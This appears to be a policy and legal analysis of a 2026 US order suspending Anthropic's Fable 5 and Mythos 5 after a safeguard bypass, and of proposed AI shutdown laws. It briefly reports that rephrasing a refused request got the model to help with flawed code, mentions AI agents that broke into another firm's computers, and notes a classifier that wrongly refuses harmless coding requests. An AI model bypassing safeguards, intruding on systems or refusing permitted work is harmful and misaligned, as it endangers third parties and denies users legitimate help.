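The day after the shutdown, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, gave the administration's side on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks claimed that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his main argument, which is that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. He had a point about consistency, since Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of what it could do.

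Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. In its first statement, it said a demonstration had found a few minor software flaws, all already known, that other public models could find without any bypass. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any company.

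Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked, but it is less clear whether it also refused to repair the model. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A person close to Anthropic said it had never refused to fix anything. Both could be describing the same calls, because a company that thinks a flaw is minor may decline to take its product down but still be willing to work on the flaw. Ninety minutes would not have been enough time to train and test a new safeguard.

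The two sides also disagree about what the government had accepted before the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In a weaker account from the company's side, Anthropic notified officials of the release several times and they did not object. An official complained that Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said publicly that a bypass was possible, so the government very likely already knew this on 12 June.

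#### What outsiders and later tests found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that the researchers rephrased a request that Fable 5 had first refused, and the model then helped with code known to contain flaws. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Defenders have to find a flaw to repair it, and attackers can use the same information, so she doubted that Anthropic could block attackers without hindering defenders. She told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

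Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution. A source familiar with the administration's thinking raised a different objection, that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", but this does not answer her technical argument.

About 100 security professionals, from companies including Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They conceded that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but argued that other models could do the kind of review Amazon got from Fable 5. Most of them had probably not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what other models can do than of what the bypass involved.

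On 30 June, Anthropic published the results of its own tests, in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write an equivalent demonstration. A company source told Reuters that developers had already patched the flaws.

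#### What the government knew

The government has not published its evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

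Officials made two more serious allegations through the press. One official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's tests contradict this, at least for the technique in Amazon's report. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how officials had learned of this, and Anthropic said they had not raised it in conversations about the order.

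On the public evidence, Anthropic was right that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Several weaker models offered the same ability, so shutting down Fable 5 did not take it away from attackers. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which would be hard to reconcile with a grave flaw in the model.

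The better argument for stopping the model is that someone might find another bypass. Amazon had found this one within two days, and Anthropic itself had described the abilities behind the safeguards as dangerous. A short pause while CAISI checked for a wider weakness would have been defensible for the same reason that China and EASA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, which was that they could not rule out a common cause. That reasoning makes it harder to justify keeping Fable 5 off for 18 days, since the repair that brought it back dealt with the bypass already found.

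Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is contesting the label in court. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the June order.

### Customers, resellers and security teams

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. Security teams probably lost more, because companies had been using Mythos since April to look for flaws and test their defences, and Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations in early June. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that defenders had a limited time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of such models, and that the order shortened it (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension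 Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). CISA's order against Orion had a similar drawback.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so the halt also affected their customers. Those customers had to wait longer for Fable 5 to return. On 30 June Anthropic gave a date for restoring the model on its own services, but for the three clouds it promised only to do so "as quickly as possible".

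Other companies had built Claude into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to disable or reroute any connection to the two models, record when access ended and what replaced it, and check whether a supplier might still be sending requests to a suspended model. Lutnick had addressed the order only to Anthropic, but its customers could not be sure they were unaffected. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

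Some customers began looking for a supplier whose models Washington could not block. Alex Stamos, the security executive who organised the open letter, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign firms for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. If many did so, the order moved some work from a model the government can stop in an evening to models that nobody can fully recall.

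### The reaction of allied governments

The order made no exception for allies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance". The EU opened talks with the White House. Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency.

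Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but called those concerns a shared problem. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be making a mistake if it did not diversify its suppliers.

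Many European politicians drew the same lesson more sharply. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports the views of several, including Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a model they were using. After three days, the hospitals can only have been trying it out, but his complaint would be stronger for a model that had been in use for a year.

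IAPP's article disputes that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, because the models were unavailable in the United States as well as in France. That equal treatment lasted two weeks. From 26 June, American organisations on the government's list could use Mythos 5 again but European organisations could not, so Regnier's warning about discrimination proved justified. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

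### How the models came back

Lutnick's order set no conditions for the models' return beyond a licence application, so Anthropic and the government had to negotiate them. Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and officials arranged meetings for them at the Commerce Department and with the CIA. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think are impossible for any current model. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous a bypass is.

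On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these partners, including government agencies. The approval also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

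The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the danger lies mainly in who uses the model, because the government knew every organisation on its list but could not vet every member of the public. Restoring access only to listed organisations is also close to one of the partial restrictions that the Center for Data Innovation recommends, limiting the most capable models to approved users. The government could perhaps have started with that restriction on 12 June and spared security teams two weeks without the model.

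Restoring access for Anthropic's foreign employees may also have helped the repair. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it let Boeing fly test aircraft. Lutnick's first order had no similar exception for engineers, so any foreign national at Anthropic needed a licence to work with the models until 26 June.

#### The new safeguard and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Users see a notice when Fable 5 blocks a request, and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards.

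The classifier also refuses harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to close the gap would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's description partly supports her prediction. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these mistakes. The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, so it does not show how Fable 5 would perform against a different one.

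#### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In his letter, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic set out its side in more detail:

- Before releasing a model that is significantly more capable in areas that matter to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with testing.
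- It will quickly notify officials of significant bypasses or patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, though its simplicity would probably raise its scores on the last two. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about something more precise than whether the flaw was "serious".

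The classifier was a specific repair that CAISI could test, but the promises are vaguer. "Protocols" for future models could mean almost anything. The public learned of the 30 June letter, like the two before it, mainly through journalists who had seen it, whereas Italy published its terms for ChatGPT in a decision that anyone could compare with OpenAI's website.

Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the possibility of another shutdown could remain a concern during the sale.

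## Whether export law allowed the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement, so it still matters whether he had the power to impose it. He probably could require a licence for foreign employees who work directly with the models' weights, but probably not for ordinary customers, because they receive only the models' answers. No court has settled the question, since the customer that sued dropped its case after the models became available again.

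### A private letter with immediate force

The Commerce Department usually controls an export by publishing a rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can instead send an "is informed" letter, which is confidential and takes effect at once.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a wider restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every "foreign person" in the world. That term excludes U.S. citizens, permanent residents and refugees, so Anthropic could not have sorted its users correctly even by checking their passports.

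Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the two provisions that Lutnick had cited. One is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation that, as published by BIS, allows the bureau to require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The regulation applies even to items that aren't on a control list, so Commerce did not have to list Fable 5 first.

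A risk of diversion can justify controls on sales to friendly countries, because a buyer in France might pass the item to Russia. But Lutnick restricted all exports of the two models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement that applies regardless of the user's country and purpose.

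The other provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, concerns emerging technology that is essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a single company, and those controls are not limited to a few countries. However, it covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. The agencies must also consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether controls would keep it from spreading.

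Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global reported. He may be right that letters under the military-intelligence regulation don't need such a review. But his answer is hard to reconcile with section 4817, unless the government had already identified this technology in an earlier process.

Lutnick therefore relied on a regulation that allows quick action but concerns particular countries, and on a statute that could support broader controls, but only after a public process. Citing both does not obviously allow him to impose broad controls quickly.

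### The weights

Both provisions require an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in the U.S. Code (2021), defines the term to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second part of that definition is the basis of the deemed-export rule. With a hosted model, the export might be the weights, the model's answers or access to the model.

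The weights are the easiest case, Rozenshtein argues, because they are the technology. An engineer who can open the file has received everything needed to run the model except the computers. Copying the file to a server abroad would also be an export. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and would not affect the public's access.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put some model weights on Commerce's export control list. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mayer Brown, before June Commerce had never claimed export control over a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code.

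The regulations exempt software that its developer has made widely available, and the essay in the Harvard Law Review calls this exemption a plausible way out for Anthropic. The exemption seems to fit an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, better than Fable 5, which the public could use only as a service.

### The answers

Rozenshtein also considers whether the models' answers could be exports. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a user in another country, that answer might qualify as technology, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it.

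This theory matches what officials feared, but it covers only dangerous answers. A translated contract or a recipe does not help anyone build a controlled item. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones, which was in dispute.

Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory either. He required a licence for the models, without mentioning individual answers or identifying the controlled items they might help someone develop.

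### Access to the model

That leaves access. The order applied to foreign users both inside and outside the United States, and the law treats the two groups differently.

Suppose a Canadian programmer in Boston asks Fable 5 a question. Under the deemed-export rule, Anthropic exports something only if it releases technology or source code to her. She sees her question and the reply, but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

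How export law treats ordinary software also supports Anthropic. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code. A company can therefore let a foreign employee in Boston run a program without this counting as an export to her home country. A Fable 5 customer receives even less, because Anthropic does not give customers a copy of the program.

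If the programmer goes home to Toronto, the question is whether Anthropic has sent the model out of the United States. BIS considered similar questions about cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, it consistently said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. An agency can change its interpretation, but if it does so in a confidential letter, companies that relied on the old one get no warning.

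Commerce could reply that access gradually transfers the model to its users. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the regulations still exclude object code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be the more practical way to copy. But distillation takes many queries, so the risk of it better justifies limiting bulk use than cutting off a programmer who asks ten questions a day.

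The House has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. One chamber's vote does not prove what existing law means, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, but together with the three advisory opinions it makes Lutnick's reading difficult to defend.

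### Other laws he might have used

The Export Control Reform Act also lets the president control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services, even when nothing is exported. Commerce could perhaps use that power to stop Anthropic from serving Russian military intelligence, but it would be a weak basis for cutting off a law firm in Toronto.

The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the Tornado Cash sanctions. IEEPA protects the free exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films, and a chatbot's answers may count. The Export Control Reform Act generally does not let Commerce restrict anything that IEEPA protects, and section 4817 contains the same limit, although the Harvard essay presents this protection as one that the export regulations lack. The same argument can therefore be made against Lutnick's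 order, though no court has decided whether an AI model's answers qualify as informational materials.

If a court had read "export" as strictly as the appeals court read "property" in the Tornado Cash ruling, it would probably have held that Commerce needed new authority from Congress to issue the order.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The company asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

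Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers and interfered with a contractual right to use Fable 5. The company called the model "integral" to building and running its platform, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That claim is hard to believe because the model had been public for only three days, but Legion did not need to prove it to show that the order had cut off the company's access.

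Export law would have made the case difficult to win. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets people challenge their decisions in court. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, said a similar exemption in an earlier law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". Courts will generally still hear a claim that an agency acted outside its statute or violated the Constitution. This may be why Legion focused on the limits of Commerce's authority.

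Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce can end most such cases the same way, by lifting the order before a judge rules, and can then use the same legal theory again.

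### No standard, test or hearing

Airlines could ask a court to review the 737 MAX order, and Cruise could demand a hearing within 21 days. Lutnick told Anthropic only how to apply for a licence. Under the military-intelligence regulation, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so it would normally refuse one. The models returned through negotiation instead.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about the missing standards in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They wanted to know whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and who would decide when the public could use Fable 5 again. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order.

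*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards Commerce could have used. It could weigh how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. On the public evidence about Amazon's bypass, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online under the first standard and gone offline under the second.

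Hoefer takes the second standard seriously, because a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act after the ability has spread. He also thinks it is easier to apply, since officials would not have to track every other model in the world. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that a regulator could call dangerous, so this standard gives officials wide discretion over whom to stop. CAISI already tests models for the government, but Commerce has never published which test results lead to which restrictions.

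### The case for acting first

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's defence of the order. The defence is that officials who believe foreigners could obtain a dangerous capability should stop the export first and settle the technical argument later. Nobody can take back what has already left the country, and a public consultation would tell attackers about the weakness while they could still use it.

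That is a good argument for the order's first few days, but it doesn't explain why the order had no end date. No second body had to confirm Lutnick's order, whereas Italy's urgent order against ChatGPT would have lapsed after 30 days without the full board's approval.

Some critics doubt that export controls suit software at all. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors track goods by serial number. That objection applies to open-weight models, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted, and Anthropic switched them off within five hours. The order was easy to carry out, but its legal basis was weak.

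Commerce could also have acted both quickly and publicly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could describe the models it is concerned about in a temporary category on its control list, so that every developer would know which features make a model subject to export controls.

BIS did issue a public rule on a related subject on 19 November 2026. It took effect immediately, with 60 days for comments afterwards. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop customers from avoiding chip controls by renting the same chips in a third country.

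The November rule controls the sale of chips, which a company can plainly export. That avoids the problem in the June order but leaves open whether using a hosted model is an export. The rule also formally removed the old listing for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce therefore still has no published control written for AI models.

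### Licensing without a statute

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. The executive order stated that this part did not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models.

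*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the order against Anthropic made the framework voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

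The think tank calls the Anthropic order a "stark contradiction" of the June executive order. It probably was not a legal contradiction, because the licensing disclaimer limited only what that part of the executive order authorised, and Lutnick relied on export law. The criticism is stronger as a practical matter, and the best evidence for it is Kessler's reply to a congressman who asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. A developer that hears this will treat a request to delay a launch as close to an order.

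It is less certain how often Commerce would carry out the threat. No similar letter to another AI developer has become public, but "is informed" letters are normally confidential, so that is weak evidence that none exists. The legal doubts may not restrain the department much, because a developer that wanted to test them would have to keep serving foreigners and risk criminal penalties, or switch its model off and wait for a court to rule.

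An unpublished framework also makes favouritism hard for the public to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Even so, the think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic does not oppose such a power in principle. Days before the letter, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

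## Powers written for AI: the EU AI Act, the US bills and the courts

Lutnick turned to export law in June because Congress had never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model. The European Union has such a law, and the law's strongest power over AI models became enforceable in August 2026. Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create similar US laws. California has gone to court under much older laws, asking a judge to restrain OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers.

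### What the EU can do now

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained component inside it.

Under Article 79, a national authority must investigate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority can ban the system from its national market or recall it. Other member states and the Commission then normally have three months to object.

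Withdrawal only stops further supply, but the Act defines recall to include disabling a system that customers already have. An authority could therefore make a company switch off copies in use, which the FDA's decree against Multidata did not do.

This power has applied since 2 August 2026, but few breaches can trigger it yet. The Act's most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those employers use to choose staff. In 2026 the EU postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as toys. Until then, a national authority must rely mostly on the Act's outright bans and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. The new ban on tools that digitally undress people adds another ground for using the power, one that would have covered Grok's image function in January.

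Article 93 lets the Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first demand documents and test the model itself. It can also open talks with the company and make any safety commitments binding. A company that ignores the Article 93 request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covered only the high-risk rules.

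On paper, Article 93 is the closest thing anywhere to a standing power to ground a frontier model. But it has no emergency timetable, so the Commission would have to work out how to act within a day. The Act also defines recall only for AI systems, not models, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Commission's power covers the EU market, so a company could probably comply by blocking users there, as OpenAI did in Italy.

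No authority appears to have used either article to take an AI product offline. When Grok's images caused an outcry, the Commission investigated under its law on online platforms instead. The Commission has had its power for only four months, and using it normally starts with an evaluation, so the lack of cases is still weak evidence about whether it would use the power.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

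The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the more detailed of the two American bills. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Much of the bill concerns safety plans and outside auditors.

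The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The feared incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- Giving help, of a kind that is not publicly available, in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
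- Carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- Evading the control of its developer or of a user.

An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster would come much later. If a model could help someone build a weapon over the next two years, the risk arguably exists today. A court might require a more urgent threat, but the sponsors could settle this by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

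The definition also leaves unclear whether a model's help is dangerous if rival models offer the same help, the question that divided Anthropic and the government in June. The weapons clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", which would have favoured Anthropic because other public models found the same software flaws. However, a separate exception for publicly accessible information requires a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival chatbot would not count. The bill therefore gives some support to both standards that Hoefer described. Scale would have been a better argument for Anthropic, because a few minor flaws that developers had already patched were unlikely to injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

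#### What an order could cover

Under the bill, the secretary could stop a model completely or restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. An order could also apply only while particular safeguards are missing. Commerce could have used a partial order to let listed organisations use Mythos 5 on 12 June, rather than two weeks later. The option of a partial order fits the Center for Data Innovation's case for partial restrictions, but the bill does not require the secretary to try one first.

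An order could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally, even if the public has never had access to it. This would go well beyond grounding a product, as if the FAA could halt work on a prototype inside Boeing's factory. The argument for such a power is that an AI agent, unlike a half-built aircraft, can do damage from inside its developer's own network.

An order would still apply if the developer retrained its model slightly and renamed it, unless the secretary had chosen otherwise. It would cover versions made by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another, and any later model trained "in substantial part" on the stopped model's weights or answers. Germany's power to ban a trading strategy has no such rule in the provisions described earlier, so a supervisor there may have to argue about whether a rewritten program is the same one.

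The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. That probably includes a cloud company that keeps running the model for the developer, but probably not a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and runs them alone. The bill would therefore treat the stranger's copy as a forbidden model without clearly forbidding the stranger to use it.

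#### An invented order, day by day

The secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis and lasts up to 90 days at a time.

A hypothetical company, Larkspur, hosts a model that starts helping strangers attack the control systems of water plants. On Monday 1 March 2027, Commerce serves a provisional order that ends public access to the model at once. Commerce gives no advance notice because it has decided in writing that the danger leaves no time for it. Larkspur waits until the last possible day to request a hearing, and Commerce takes the full time allowed to decide.

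| Date in 2027 | What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Larkspur switches off public access | An order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 4 March | Commerce sends Congress a copy | It has 3 days |
| 11 March | Larkspur applies for a hearing | It has 10 days |
| 10 April | Commerce rules against Larkspur after the hearing | It has 30 days from the application |
| 12 April | Commerce issues a final order, and Larkspur sues | Commerce must act before the provisional order lapses on 15 April |
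| 22 April | The court sets a schedule | It has 10 days |
| 11 July | The final order lapses, unless Commerce has renewed it | Each final order or renewal lasts at most 90 days |

A quicker option for Larkspur is to fix its model and apply to have the order lifted. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe the repair, if one is possible. Commerce must answer the application within 14 days and must lift the order once Larkspur meets the criteria. Perez found no AI law, standard or company policy that fully specified when a stopped system could run again, so this part of the bill would be an advance.

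The deadlines also penalise delay by Commerce. If Larkspur has asked for a hearing, Commerce cannot issue a final order until it has ruled, but the provisional order still lapses on day 45. Commerce cannot issue another on the same facts. Renewals of a final order have no overall limit, but each requires a new finding based on the current facts.

The weak point is the first six weeks, until 12 April, when no court could hear Larkspur's case unless the company argued that the law or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. An order lasting 18 days, as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, would end before an ordinary legal challenge could begin. The public might not see the order, because Commerce would only have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

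#### Proof, penalties and the president

At the hearing, Commerce would have to give Larkspur all the information it had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief, a fairly low standard. The secretary who had issued the order could choose the hearing officer.

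A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Under that test, judges usually check whether the agency reasoned properly and do not decide the technical question again. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million, with each day counting as a separate violation. Wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

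The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue over it.

This might not have prevented the June 2026 order. Lutnick justified it by the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and he could argue that this is a different ground from fear of a catastrophe. A developer would have to persuade a judge that such fear was a substantial part of the real reason. If the sponsors want to stop officials from using export law to take models offline, they need to name export law in the clause.

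Frazier complained that nobody knew who could order a shutdown, what it would cover or what proof it would need. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, addresses the first two questions well but the third poorly.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

An order to stop a model is useful only if the company can carry it out. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from California Democrat Ted Lieu, would make large AI companies build that ability in advance. The EU already requires this of firms that trade by algorithm.

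The bill covers a company if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or a similar channel.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year. Until it did, a start-up with a very capable model but little revenue would be exempt, whereas an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could apply to a developer of any size. A company that only publishes weights for download may also be exempt, since a download is not obviously similar to a hosted service.

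Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Airlines repaired the A320 by returning to an earlier version of its software, and the same option would matter to a hospital or power company that depended on a model. The department would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

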